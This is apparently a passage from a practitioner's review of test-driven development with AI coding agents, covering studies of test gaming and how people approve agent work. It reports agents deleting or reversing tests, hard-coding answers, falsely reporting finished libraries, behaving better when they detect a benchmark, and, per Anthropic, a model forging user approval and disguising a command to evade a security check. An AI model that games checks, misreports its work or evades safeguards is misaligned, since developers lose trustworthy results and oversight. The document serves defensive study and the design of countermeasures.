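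A stricter prompt seems to do little harm, since the choice of prompt made no significant difference to success on the unaltered problems. But it reduced cheating much less in large projects. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one.

Many TDD instructions resemble the looser prompts. Under the rule in the discount example, the agent must change the code and leave the test alone if an approved test still fails. That rule needs an exception. If a test contradicts the request, the agent should stop and report the conflict.

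Averaged over the models, letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised violations on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that agents are more inclined to cheat once their legitimate attempts have failed. A TDD loop that runs until the tests pass creates the same pressure to cheat, so it makes sense to limit the number of attempts. Hasanli and colleagues' system, for example, allows three repairs.

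Letting the agent stop and ask for help also worked well for OpenAI's models. If it found an error in the task, it could end the run by submitting a set phrase asking for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The strict prompt had already told the agents to stop, but without this option they had to use up a fixed number of turns whatever they found, so being able to end the run evidently helped.

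The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so a team should check whether it works with its own model. One easy test is to give the agent a test that contradicts the request and see what it does. The option also slightly reduced success on ordinary tasks, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on tasks they could have solved. Someone has to answer when the agent asks, but this adds little work in a workflow with approval points, where a person is already available.

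### What newer models do

All the models tested in *ImpossibleBench* are now out of date. Newer figures come mostly from the companies that make the models and are based on different tasks, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 54% or 76%.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from April, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a reward-hacking rate of 37.5% on a set of impossible coding problems, which fell to 20.0% when the prompt discouraged gaming. Both rates were lower than those of earlier models. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. It reports that the model successfully cheated during training at or near the lowest rates of any recent model. The model also falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than its predecessors did. When an answer had leaked into its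 coding environment, it was much less likely than Claude Opus 5 to use the answer without telling the user.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes the most recent outside test, which ran Claude Fable 5.2 in a set of environments that tempt a model to take a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. In most environments, Fable 5.2 hardly ever took one.

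That looks like progress, but the results changed when peralice added a sentence to one prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate in that environment fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this work, tested only one environment, and calls the result very tentative. If it holds more widely, a model that recognises a benchmark will look more honest there than it is in ordinary use.

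Some other evidence supports that worry. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's tools linked the model's internal awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audit covers much more than coding, and cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed those choices.

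If a developer added the benchmark sentence to every prompt, it would usually be untrue, and a result from one environment is little reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

Companies can reduce test gaming while they train a model. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team filtered out training tasks whose tests didn't match the instructions, and monitored how the model reached each solution. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But Anthropic says reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance. The best current models seem to game tests less than GPT-5 did, but teams using them still need their own controls.

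### Changing the tests

An agent can delete a test, skip it, weaken its assertion or replace the expected value. In Zhong and colleagues' conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the violations by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder involved modifying the tests, which the instructions explicitly forbade. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion and added a comment explaining why the new version was right. A reviewer reading quickly could easily accept such a change.

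The standard remedy is to make the tests read-only. In *ImpossibleBench*, this blocked Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, and agents with read-only tests did better on ordinary tasks than agents that couldn't see the tests. Read-only tests can't prevent an agent from writing code that fits only the tested inputs, so they help less with models that cheat in more varied ways, such as GPT-5 and o3.

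Read-only tests need some adjustment for TDD, because the agent has to write each test before anyone can lock it. One solution is to lock each test when the developer approves it and let the agent write the next one in a new file. As a second safeguard, the build server compares the tests with the approved copies.

The lock should also cover the scripts that run the tests, the test settings and the shared sample data. An agent that can edit the settings or sample data can make a test pass without changing the test itself. The Qwen team had an automated reviewer label suspicious behaviour in a model's training runs. It flagged tampering with the scripts that run the tests in 8.25% of runs, compared with 3.69% for the tests themselves. Runs with tampering succeeded less often than average, so tampering apparently didn't help the model in that environment, which the team had already secured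 against some shortcuts.

Locking tests makes extra work for the developer when a test really does need to change, as the old checkout test did after the discount. In a project whose rules change often, the developer will have to approve many such changes. Renaming a function can also mean updating dozens of tests without changing what any of them checks, and a person has to unlock those too.

The agent must not be able to grant that approval itself. In one internal session that Anthropic describes, a check required the user's explicit approval for a destructive operation, and Fable 5.1 satisfied it by quoting approval that the user had never written. In another, a faulty security check was blocking the model's version-control commands, so the model rewrote one to keep the check from recognising it. A separate automatic control stopped the command. Anthropic found such circumventions in fewer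 than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, but it takes little effort to require approvals to come from an account the agent can't use.

### Code that fits only the tested inputs

This version of the discount function passes all three approved tests:

```python
def discounted_total(total):
    return {120: 108, 100: 90, 80: 80}[total]
```

An agent can pass the tests by writing code that returns hard-coded answers for the orders in the tests and crashes for any other order. Hard-coded answers are fine as a temporary step in test-driven development, but not if the agent stops there and reports that the feature is finished.

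In a much larger example, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents in *SpecBench* to build 30 programs, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents had a specification and could run visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. The specification required everything the hidden tests checked, so a program that met it would pass both sets.

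One agent had to build a compiler. Instead, it used an existing compiler to find the right output for each visible test and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program managing the run chose the table over the real compiler because it kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests. A team that automatically picks the attempt with the most passing tests could make the same mistake.

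Deliberate tricks like this were rare in Zhao and colleagues' study. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program could join two tables, group rows and filter groups. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping code couldn't use columns that came from a join. The researchers count any gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking. That definition is too broad, since this agent probably just never connected the parts, although the visible score is just as misleading to someone who needs the database.

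The gaps tended to be larger for larger programs. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and the agents used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which newer ones have since replaced. Even so, the pattern is a reason to check an agent's work after each small feature, before the parts of the program grow separately.

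#### When tests don't get the rule across

An agent may also fit its code too narrowly to the tests because it never worked out the rule behind them. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) studied how well models infer a rule from tests. They wrote requests that can be read two ways, such as "Remove duplicates from a list." For the list 3, 1, 3, 2, a program could keep the original order and return 3, 1, 2, or sort the numbers and return 1, 2, 3.

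Researchers gave a model the same request twice, each time with three examples. The example inputs were identical, but the expected outputs followed one rule in the first prompt and a different rule in the second. The researchers then ran both programs on at least 30 new inputs and counted a success only if each program followed the rule in its prompt on all of them.

When the request stated the rule in words, Qwen3.6-27B implemented both rules correctly in all 120 pairs. When only the tests distinguished the rules, it implemented both correctly in 60.6% of pairs. The newer Qwen3.8-27B did so in 65.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the three smaller models did far worse. Most failures were on the rule that the model did not usually choose by default. Qwen3.6-27B followed its usual choice in 92.5% of cases, but the other rule in only 66.9%.

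These were single answers from fairly small models with their reasoning mode turned off, and the models couldn't run the tests. An agent that can run them would notice many of the failures and try again. It might then find the right rule or add a special case for the example that failed.

The remedy is to state the rule in words as well as in the test. If the shop wants the discount to apply only to the part of an order above 100, a test that expects 118 for an order of 120 leaves the agent to guess why. A test name such as `test_discount_applies_only_to_the_part_above_100` states the rule in one line, and the reviewer can check the expected number against it.

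Wrong examples lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it. On one set of short exercises, Qwen3.8-27B wrote correct programs 70.9% of the time from the description alone, 79.5% with correct examples, and 47.4% with wrong ones. A developer who approves tests without checking the numbers in them may therefore do worse than one who gives the agent no tests.

#### Keeping some tests hidden

Hidden tests are the best protection against code that fits only the tested inputs. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, violations on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero. But success on the ordinary tasks also fell, because the agents had less information about what the code should do.

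As a compromise, a team can show the agent a few tests and keep others back. Liang and colleagues gave models three tests per task, chosen to be either good or bad at detecting faults. The better sets caught 92.3% of a separate collection of faulty programs and the worse sets caught 62.0%, but the choice of set made no measurable difference to the programs the models wrote. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the better sets, but it suggests that a team loses little by keeping some of its most demanding tests for the final check.

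The developer could hold back one test of the discount, such as an order of 250 that should cost 225. The hard-coded function would crash on it. The build server can run this test after the agent finishes, provided the agent can't read the server's files. For a larger feature, *SpecBench* suggests hiding tests that combine several behaviours, such as a discounted order with gift wrapping and a delivery charge.

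The main drawback of hidden tests is that somebody other than the agent has to write them. Once the developer shows the agent a failing test so that it can fix the problem, that test is no longer hidden, and the next check needs a new value. If the developer instead describes the fault in words, as the tester did in Hamdi and colleagues' study, the test stays useful for longer.

Adding more visible tests is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database program, grew by 25 points for the compiler, and hardly changed for several other tasks. The researchers concluded that extra tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked the information, and can backfire if the work is too hard for it.

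Asking the agent to check itself for gaming gave similarly mixed results. In an earlier experiment on making code run better, the same group had models review their own work whenever the visible score improved. The share of runs that raised the visible score without any real improvement fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one benchmark, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

A separate model can review the agent's work. In *ImpossibleBench*, reviewing models detected 86% to 89% of the violations on the contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4 detected only 57% to 65%, and Claude Sonnet 4 detected fewer. In one case, the task was to make Django prefer new database setting names to old ones, but the altered test required the opposite. The agent followed the test and justified the change as backward compatibility, and the reviewer accepted the explanation. Newer models would probably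 catch more violations, but this kind of review should supplement hidden tests, not replace them.

### Passing honest tests with the wrong product

An agent can leave correct tests unchanged, write code that works for every input, and still not deliver what the developer requested. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found this in *Building to the Test* when they asked agents to rebuild a data table, a web page grid with sortable rows and resizable columns. The original used the web framework React. The agents had to recreate it in another framework, Angular, as a library of reusable parts that other programs can include.

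The researchers had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser. A library doesn't display anything by itself, so the tests ran on a small demonstration page that was supposed to use it. GitHub's Copilot agent did the task 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six runs it had no access to the tests. In the other twelve it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not its source code. Half of those twelve came with a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

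The researchers then examined four features of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The last column of the table shows the number of runs in which at least one of these features was missing or unused.

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with a part unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
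| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Could run them, with the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Could run them, with the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Could run them, no warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Could run them, no warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. When they worked with the tests, they got almost perfect scores, but in seven of the twelve runs they put some of the behaviour directly into the demonstration page. Anyone who installed one of those libraries would have found a feature such as sorting missing or untried. The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it built a real but incomplete library, as the agents without tests did.

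The final messages didn't reveal the problem. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented sorting, selection and resizing, and that 222 tests had passed. It had written everything in one 1,758-line file, without a library.

Where a library part existed, Ma and colleagues checked whether the page used it by replacing the part's code with code that does nothing and rerunning the related tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library's resizing code had contributed nothing to the score. The same change in a Claude run made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Across all the runs, the researchers found 12 unused parts, and disabling them had no effect on the tests.

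The study covers one task and two models in a single agent system, so it can't show how common the problem is. The warning may have helped Claude, but with three runs per group, the difference could be chance. GPT-5.5 built the wrong thing in both warned runs where it used the tests.

The way people set up such tasks may be partly to blame. The developers wanted a library, but every test checked a web page, and none failed if the library was missing. Claude also wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without the supplied tests, but none in the runs with them. A team that supplies a test suite can't assume the agent will add tests for whatever the suite leaves out.

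Disabling a part works just as well in the discount example, where all the tests pass even if the checkout has its own copy of the calculation instead of calling `discounted_total`. The developer can temporarily make `discounted_total` return the full price and run the suite again. The function's own tests should fail, and so should the checkout test that expects 135 for an order of 150. If the checkout test still passes, the checkout isn't using the function. This is mutation testing with one very large mutant, and it takes seconds for a suite as small as the shop's. In a bigger project, someone has to decide which parts to disable and which tests should fail, so it makes sense to do this only for the parts the developer specifically requested.

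A team can also prevent the problem by having someone other than the agent write the program that uses the library. Ma and colleagues had to write separate connecting code by hand for each library to score the six runs without test access, because those agents had built no demonstration page. If a team writes such a page before the agent starts, and doesn't let the agent edit it, the tests will fail when behaviour is missing from the library. But the team must then decide in advance how other programs will call the library, a design decision it might have preferred to leave to the agent.

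## Where to put human approval and how well people review

The strict workflow stops the agent twice in every cycle so a person can approve the failing test and then the finished change. These stops are useful only if the person looks for mistakes and can recognise them at that point. The available evidence suggests that people often miss mistakes.

### What a person can approve

A developer can require approval for a plan, a list of behaviours, a failing test, a command or a code change. This table gives an example of a mistake the developer could catch at each of these points while an agent adds the 10 percent discount.

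| The person approves | A mistake they could catch | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | The agent intends to give the checkout its own copy of the calculation | How the shop's code is organised, and what the manager asked for |
| A list of behaviours | Nothing on the list makes the checkout charge the discounted price | The shop's rules and their exceptions |
| A failing test | The test expects an order of 120 to cost 118 | The right price for that order, and whether the test runs the real discount code |
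| A command | The agent is about to delete the order database to get a clean test run | What the command does, and what it can reach from this computer |
| A code change | The function contains the three tested answers and no calculation | How to read the code, and how the rest of the shop uses it |

Different people can approve different steps. The shop's manager knows the pricing rules better than the developer, so could check the list of behaviours and the expected prices, but probably couldn't judge a command or a code change.

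Commands differ from the other four because their effects may not appear in the code. If the agent deletes a database or reads a password file while it works, the final diff can show no sign of it. Even careful code review therefore can't make up for approving a command without checking it.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons they gave for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in because of a risky command. When asked where they wanted agents to pause, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Reviewing a plan, a list or a failing test is a good way to discover a misunderstanding,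 whereas a request to run `pytest` reveals almost nothing about how the agent has interpreted the task.

### How people handle commands and plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers in a coding study. The agent worked in a test environment and regularly asked them for permission to act. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it.

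Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit probably explains the drop. But even early in a session, testers missed about five in six, so asking for approval less often would not have solved most of the problem.

These figures may not apply directly to test-driven development, because the experiment was about dangerous commands, not wrong tests or faulty code. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for its auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

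In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which may be true, but the rates don't prove it. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. Plans probably need correcting more often, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for a revision. The rates do show that people regularly use the plan stage to change what the agent will do and rarely use permission prompts that way.

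Developers' own accounts also suggest that they often approve actions without reading them closely. Wu and colleagues asked about seven kinds of action, including installing software, reading secret files and running destructive commands, and 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

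Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported by volunteers, so they can't establish a cause, but they give little reason to expect that a warning or a training course will be enough to make developers review carefully.

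Developers who inspected diffs were an exception, though they may simply be more careful people. They less often approved four of the riskier kinds of action without scrutiny. These included destructive commands and changes to production settings.

A team that wants developers to review tests carefully should therefore ask them to approve as few routine commands as possible. It can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where commands can't reach anything valuable, or use an automatic check like Anthropic's. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

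Automatic command checks don't replace human approval of tests. Anthropic's check covers actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Writing a test that expects 118 is none of these, so the agent could write the wrong test and then the wrong code without interruption. Pausing the agent at the failing test requires a separate mechanism, such as a hook or an orchestrator that waits for the developer.

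### How well people judge tests

None of the studies discussed here measured how often people approve a wrong test that an agent wrote before the code. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description and a language model's assertion about the function's output, and had to decide whether each assertion was right.

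The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases. More experienced programmers were no more accurate, and neither were those who knew Python well or used language models often.

People who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for people who accepted one. In a smaller follow-up, ten participants described their reasoning aloud. They often confirmed that an assertion was wrong by working through an example that would break it. When they relied partly on a feeling that an assertion looked right or wrong, they misjudged it in 7 of 12 cases.

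Plain-language explanations didn't help overall. Some described the assertion but left out one of its conditions. People who read these were less accurate than people who read a complete explanation, and more confident than people who had no explanation. Developers should therefore read the test before the agent's description of it.

These assertions were harder to judge than a good test in the discount example. Each one stated a rule that had to hold for every possible input, whereas a test usually gives one input and one answer. The hardest assertion to reject was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. The assertion required the result to keep duplicates from the first list, so it would have rejected some correct answers. Only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the mistake.

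A concrete test would make the same question much easier. The reviewer would decide whether the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]` should produce `[1]` or `[1, 1]`, which someone who knows what the function is for can do without following any logic. In the discount example, `discounted_total(120) == 108` is also easier to check than an assertion that describes the right price for every order.

The experiment differed from test-first work in other ways. Participants could see the function's code and were told to assume it was correct. Half of the assertions, which came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were wrong. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to spot, and a reviewer who has approved thirty good tests in a row may stop expecting a bad one.

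#### Accepting and rejecting examples in TiCoder

An older system called TiCoder asked people the more concrete kind of question. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, designed it to settle what a request means before the user reads any code. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests from the user's request.
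2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly, and asks the user whether that test is right.
4. The user accepts it, rejects it or says that the behaviour is undefined.
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict an acceptance or rejection, and can then ask about another test.

To find the most useful test, TiCoder scores each one by counting the candidates that pass and the candidates that fail, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. With ten candidates, a test that five pass and five fail scores 1, and either answer from the user eliminates half of them. A test that only one candidate passes scores 1/9. A test that all ten pass scores 0, and asking about it would waste the user's time.

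One request was for a function that recognises lowercase words joined with an underscore. TiCoder might prompt the user to decide whether `aa_bb_cc` should count. If the user wants exactly two words and says no, TiCoder discards the programs that accept three. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives an example in which the request is to find the elements that two lists share, and the user settles how to handle duplicates by rejecting a single test. The problem is almost the same as the one in the assertion that 90% of people got wrong.

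Fakhoury and colleagues tried the system with 15 Microsoft staff and doctoral students. Each person did three short tasks, and each task offered five candidate programs, only one of them correct. In one task, participants saw the programs straight away. In another, they first accepted or rejected two tests, and in the third, they supplied the expected outputs for two test inputs.

| What people did before choosing a program | Tasks completed correctly | Average time | Reported mental load, out of 100 |
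|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Accepted or rejected two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied the outputs for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Accepting or rejecting tests significantly improved accuracy, while the smaller gain from supplying outputs could have been due to chance. Both reduced mental load, and neither made a statistically significant difference to the time taken.

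This is encouraging, but the study was small and used simple functions and GPT-3.5. TiCoder also removed one or two wrong programs after each set of correct answers, so part of the improvement came from having fewer programs to compare. A developer who approves one test for one agent doesn't get that help.

One function had to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer accepted it, but when TiCoder hid the answer and participants had to supply it, half of them wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted a test that wrongly expected 3.

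This complicates the advice to write down the expected price before seeing the agent's test, because the person's answer may be wrong. The advice still makes sense if the developer compares the two answers, since someone who wrote 3 and then sees the agent's 0 has a reason to reread the request. TiCoder made no such comparison and discarded every correct program because it trusted the person's answer. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let people skip a question. Likewise, a developer who isn't sure about a price should ask the manager before approving the test.

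The paper also contains a much larger experiment in which a program replaced the users and answered TiCoder's questions by consulting the correct solution. One simulated accept-or-reject answer raised the accuracy of GPT-4-32k on a set of short Python exercises from 67% to 82%. Because the simulated user never made a mistake, this is an upper limit on what real users could achieve. Liang and colleagues also say the two experiments should be kept separate, since a reference solution can answer questions that a real user would find ambiguous or hard to answer. Only the study with 15 people measured how often users answer correctly.

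### Reviewing the finished change

The developer reads code at the second approval in a cycle. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 55% had difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Many also didn't trust the agent's own report, since 41% often met agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

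Another model can help by reading the change first. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on changes from GitHub projects that contained bugs people had confirmed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards, counting only its five most serious comments. Human reviewers had presumably missed the second group, so an AI reviewer may well catch things a person doesn't.

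It also missed more than a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, so it can't simply replace human reviewers. AI reviewers did worse on larger and more mixed changes, and on bugs that required connecting distant parts of the code. Some trusted a misleading description of the change. It therefore makes sense to give the reviewing model the manager's request, the approved tests and the diff, but not the agent's account of what it did.

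Large changes are harder for both people and models to review, which is a good reason to review an agent's work in small portions. But small portions mean more interruptions.

### Twenty-four stops or three

Suppose a feature takes 12 cycles. If the developer approves both the test and the change in each cycle, they have to stop 24 times. If they approve only the plan, the complete list of tests, and the final change, they stop three times.

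At two minutes each, 24 stops take 48 minutes. The total is probably higher, because the agent waits each time until the developer notices, and the developer has to remember what the current test was about. If the agent also asks permission for two commands per cycle, the developer receives 48 requests in all. After about that many requests, Anthropic's testers were catching only one dangerous command in twenty. No study has shown that people's judgement of tests declines in the same way, but the twenty-fourth approval probably gets less thought than the first.

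With only three stops, though, the last one covers the code from all 12 cycles. If the agent made a poor design decision in the second cycle, the developer may have to reject most of the work, or may accept it because redoing it would take so much effort.

The developer can still check all 12 expected values with fewer stops if the list of tests includes them. Seeing the values together can also make mistakes easier to spot. For example, if one line has an order of 120 costing 118 and the next has an order of 100 costing 90, the two prices follow different interpretations of the discount, and someone comparing the lines has a good chance of noticing.

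A reasonable compromise for this feature has six stops:

- The developer approves the plan.
- The developer approves the list of tests, with an expected answer for each.
- The developer approves the first failing test on its own, to check that the agent turns list items into tests properly.
- The developer reviews the code after every four cycles, which makes three more stops.

A script or a second agent can compare the remaining tests with the approved list, and the developer sees them again alongside the code. The agent should also stop whenever it finds a test that contradicts the request.

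This arrangement is based on judgement rather than research findings. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a research review, suggests comparing targeted questions with approval of every test to see how interruptions trade off against wrong expected answers.

TiCoder's method offers a good way to choose which tests deserve a separate stop for approval: those on which two sensible programs would give different results. The developer can ask the agent to list the inputs whose answers depend on how the request is read. For the discount, an order of 120 could cost 108 or 118, an order of exactly 100 could cost 90 or 100, and an order of 100.01 could cost 90.01 or 90.00 depending on the rounding. An order of 80 costs 80 under every reading, so it doesn't need its own stop.

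A team can also borrow Anthropic's method to measure how well its approvals work. Someone occasionally changes an expected value in a test before it goes to the reviewer, and records whether the reviewer notices. The team should agree to this in advance, and whoever plants the error needs to remove it afterwards. If reviewers approve most of the planted errors, adding more approval steps is unlikely to help.

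### Approving examples once with Approved Scenarios

Developers can also reduce the load by making each approval last longer. Ivett Ördög's Approved Scenarios pattern does this with files of readable examples that a person confirms once and sees again only when the results change. Augmented Coding Patterns' *Approved Fixtures* describes it under what appears to be its earlier name. An approved file for the shop could look like this:

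```
order total | customer pays
      80.00 |         80.00
     100.00 |         90.00
     100.01 |         90.01
     120.00 |        108.00
```

A small program called a test runner reads each line, puts the order through the shop's checkout, and writes the file again with the prices that the checkout actually charged. If every price is the same, the file doesn't change and nobody has to look at it. If the agent accidentally replaces "100 or more" with "more than 100", the developer sees this difference:

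```
-    100.00 |         90.00
+    100.00 |        100.00
```

The developer can reject the change without reading any code. If the manager did change the rule, the developer approves the new line, and it becomes the expected result.

Someone has to check the test runner carefully at the start, because a faulty runner would make every line in the file meaningless. After that, each new test adds one line to the file. For the 12 behaviours in the larger feature, a person would review the runner once and a 12-line table once. Later work on another part of the shop would not stop for approval unless it changed a price.

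The files can describe more than a single function. In one example from Augmented Coding Patterns, the file for a discounted purchase lists the customer's basket, the requests that the checkout sends to other services, and the final order. A reviewer can see that the discount lowers the total from 1,250 to 1,000 and that the payment request is also for 1,000. The file would therefore expose a checkout that ignores the discount function. Another example shows the Game of Life, a simple simulation, as a grid of dots and hashes before and after one step, so a person can check the pattern by eye.

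It matters whether the person writes the example before or after the code. ACCU's *UI Development with BDD and Approval Testing* describes the usual procedure for approval testing, the older technique behind the pattern. The program runs, a person checks its output, and the tool stores that output as approved. People therefore see the program's answer before they have worked out their own, which makes it easy to accept a plausible mistake. skills.sh's *bdd with approvals*, a skill for coding agents, instead calls for writing the approved file before the implementation. The test then fails until the code's output matches the file, which preserves the red phase.

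Matteo Vaccari of Thoughtworks recommends a similar approach and credits Ördög for part of it. In *A Harness for Behaviour*, Vaccari (2026) has the AI build the test runner and draft a table of examples, which a person then checks and extends. In his example, two long tests of a web greeting are reduced to two addresses and the text each should return, and the person adds the missing case of an empty name. Vaccari wants tests to be data rather than code, partly so that he can easily spot when an AI changes them.

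Reviewers need to check a table carefully even when it is easy to read. One of Vaccari's own tables appears below a rule for a shop's stock: if an order takes the stock below a safe level, the shop should reorder enough to bring it to twice that level. In one row the safe level is 10, and the shop starts with 14 items, sells 5 and reorders 20. That would bring the stock to 29, but the rule calls for 20, so either the rule or the row is wrong. A reviewer has to do one line of arithmetic to find the conflict.

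In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Böckeler reports that some of her colleagues get good results with the pattern but use it selectively, because it is easier to apply in some areas than in others. A reviewer can judge a price or a board position at a glance but not a 200-line financial report, and a person who approves a report with a wrong figure makes that figure the expected result. Böckeler later tried the approach herself, and in *TDD inside the agent loop* she calls it a good building block for confidence in agents' code. These practitioners are reporting impressions, and none of them measured how many wrong examples people approve.

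The approved files need the same protection as approved tests, because the runner overwrites them with the program's current output. If an agent runs the runner and commits the new results, a wrong price can become the approved one.

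## Whether the test-first order improves the results

Four experiments compared agents told to follow TDD with agents that had no such instruction, and none found a reliable improvement. In one of them, the agents following TDD used several times as many tokens. A fifth experiment reported large gains, but its system also let the agent run its tests and revise its work up to ten times, and the repeated revision seems to explain most of the gain. In all five, no person checked the failing tests, so the results are weak evidence about workflows where someone does.

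### Building the same program with and without TDD

In *TDD inside the agent loop*, Böckeler had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build three small programs from scratch: a checker for medical appointment codes, the report generator mentioned earlier, and a loyalty-points system. Every agent had to write tests that ran at least 80% of its code, so those without TDD instructions wrote plenty of tests too. The agents therefore differed in how they worked rather than in whether they had tests.

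There were five batches, three of them for the report generator. Each contained two programs from agents told to use TDD and two from agents without that instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the programs by quality without knowing how the agents had worked:

- For the appointment codes and in the first report batch, the two non-TDD programs took first and second place.
- The second report batch also included two programs from agents told only to write their tests first. The TDD programs came fourth and last out of six.
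- Before the third report batch, Böckeler strengthened the instructions on design and refactoring. One TDD program then came first, and the other, from the same prompt, came last.
- For the loyalty system, the non-TDD programs came first and last.

Opus later read the session logs, this time knowing which agents had used TDD, and suggested a reason for the slightly worse results. The other agents designed the whole program before writing anything. The TDD agents developed the design one test at a time and rarely revised it, so the program often kept the structure they had chosen to pass the first test. They also never implemented behaviour they hadn't thought to test. In the discount example, an agent might make `discounted_total` return a single number because the first test checks only that, and then struggle when the checkout also has to show how much the customer saved.

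This explanation is plausible, but the rankings are too unstable to prove that TDD made the programs worse. The three report batches reused the same two non-TDD programs, so there were only six non-TDD programs. In the first batch, Opus ranked one of the reused programs first and found no correctness bugs in it. In the next two batches, Opus ranked that program below the other reused one, and in the last it reported that unusual numeric values made the program crash. The rankings also mixed correctness with tidiness. A TDD agent wrote the only loyalty program in which Opus found no bugs, but Opus ranked it third because its design was untidy.

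The mutation scores were similar. TDD suites scored about 93% on the appointment codes, compared with 90% and 92% for the others, but were slightly behind on the loyalty system. The TDD suites were also much shorter, with 20 to 51 tests per program, compared with 58 to 107 for the others. Opus tended to treat a thin suite as a weakness, but getting similar scores from less than half as many tests could help a person who has to read and approve them.

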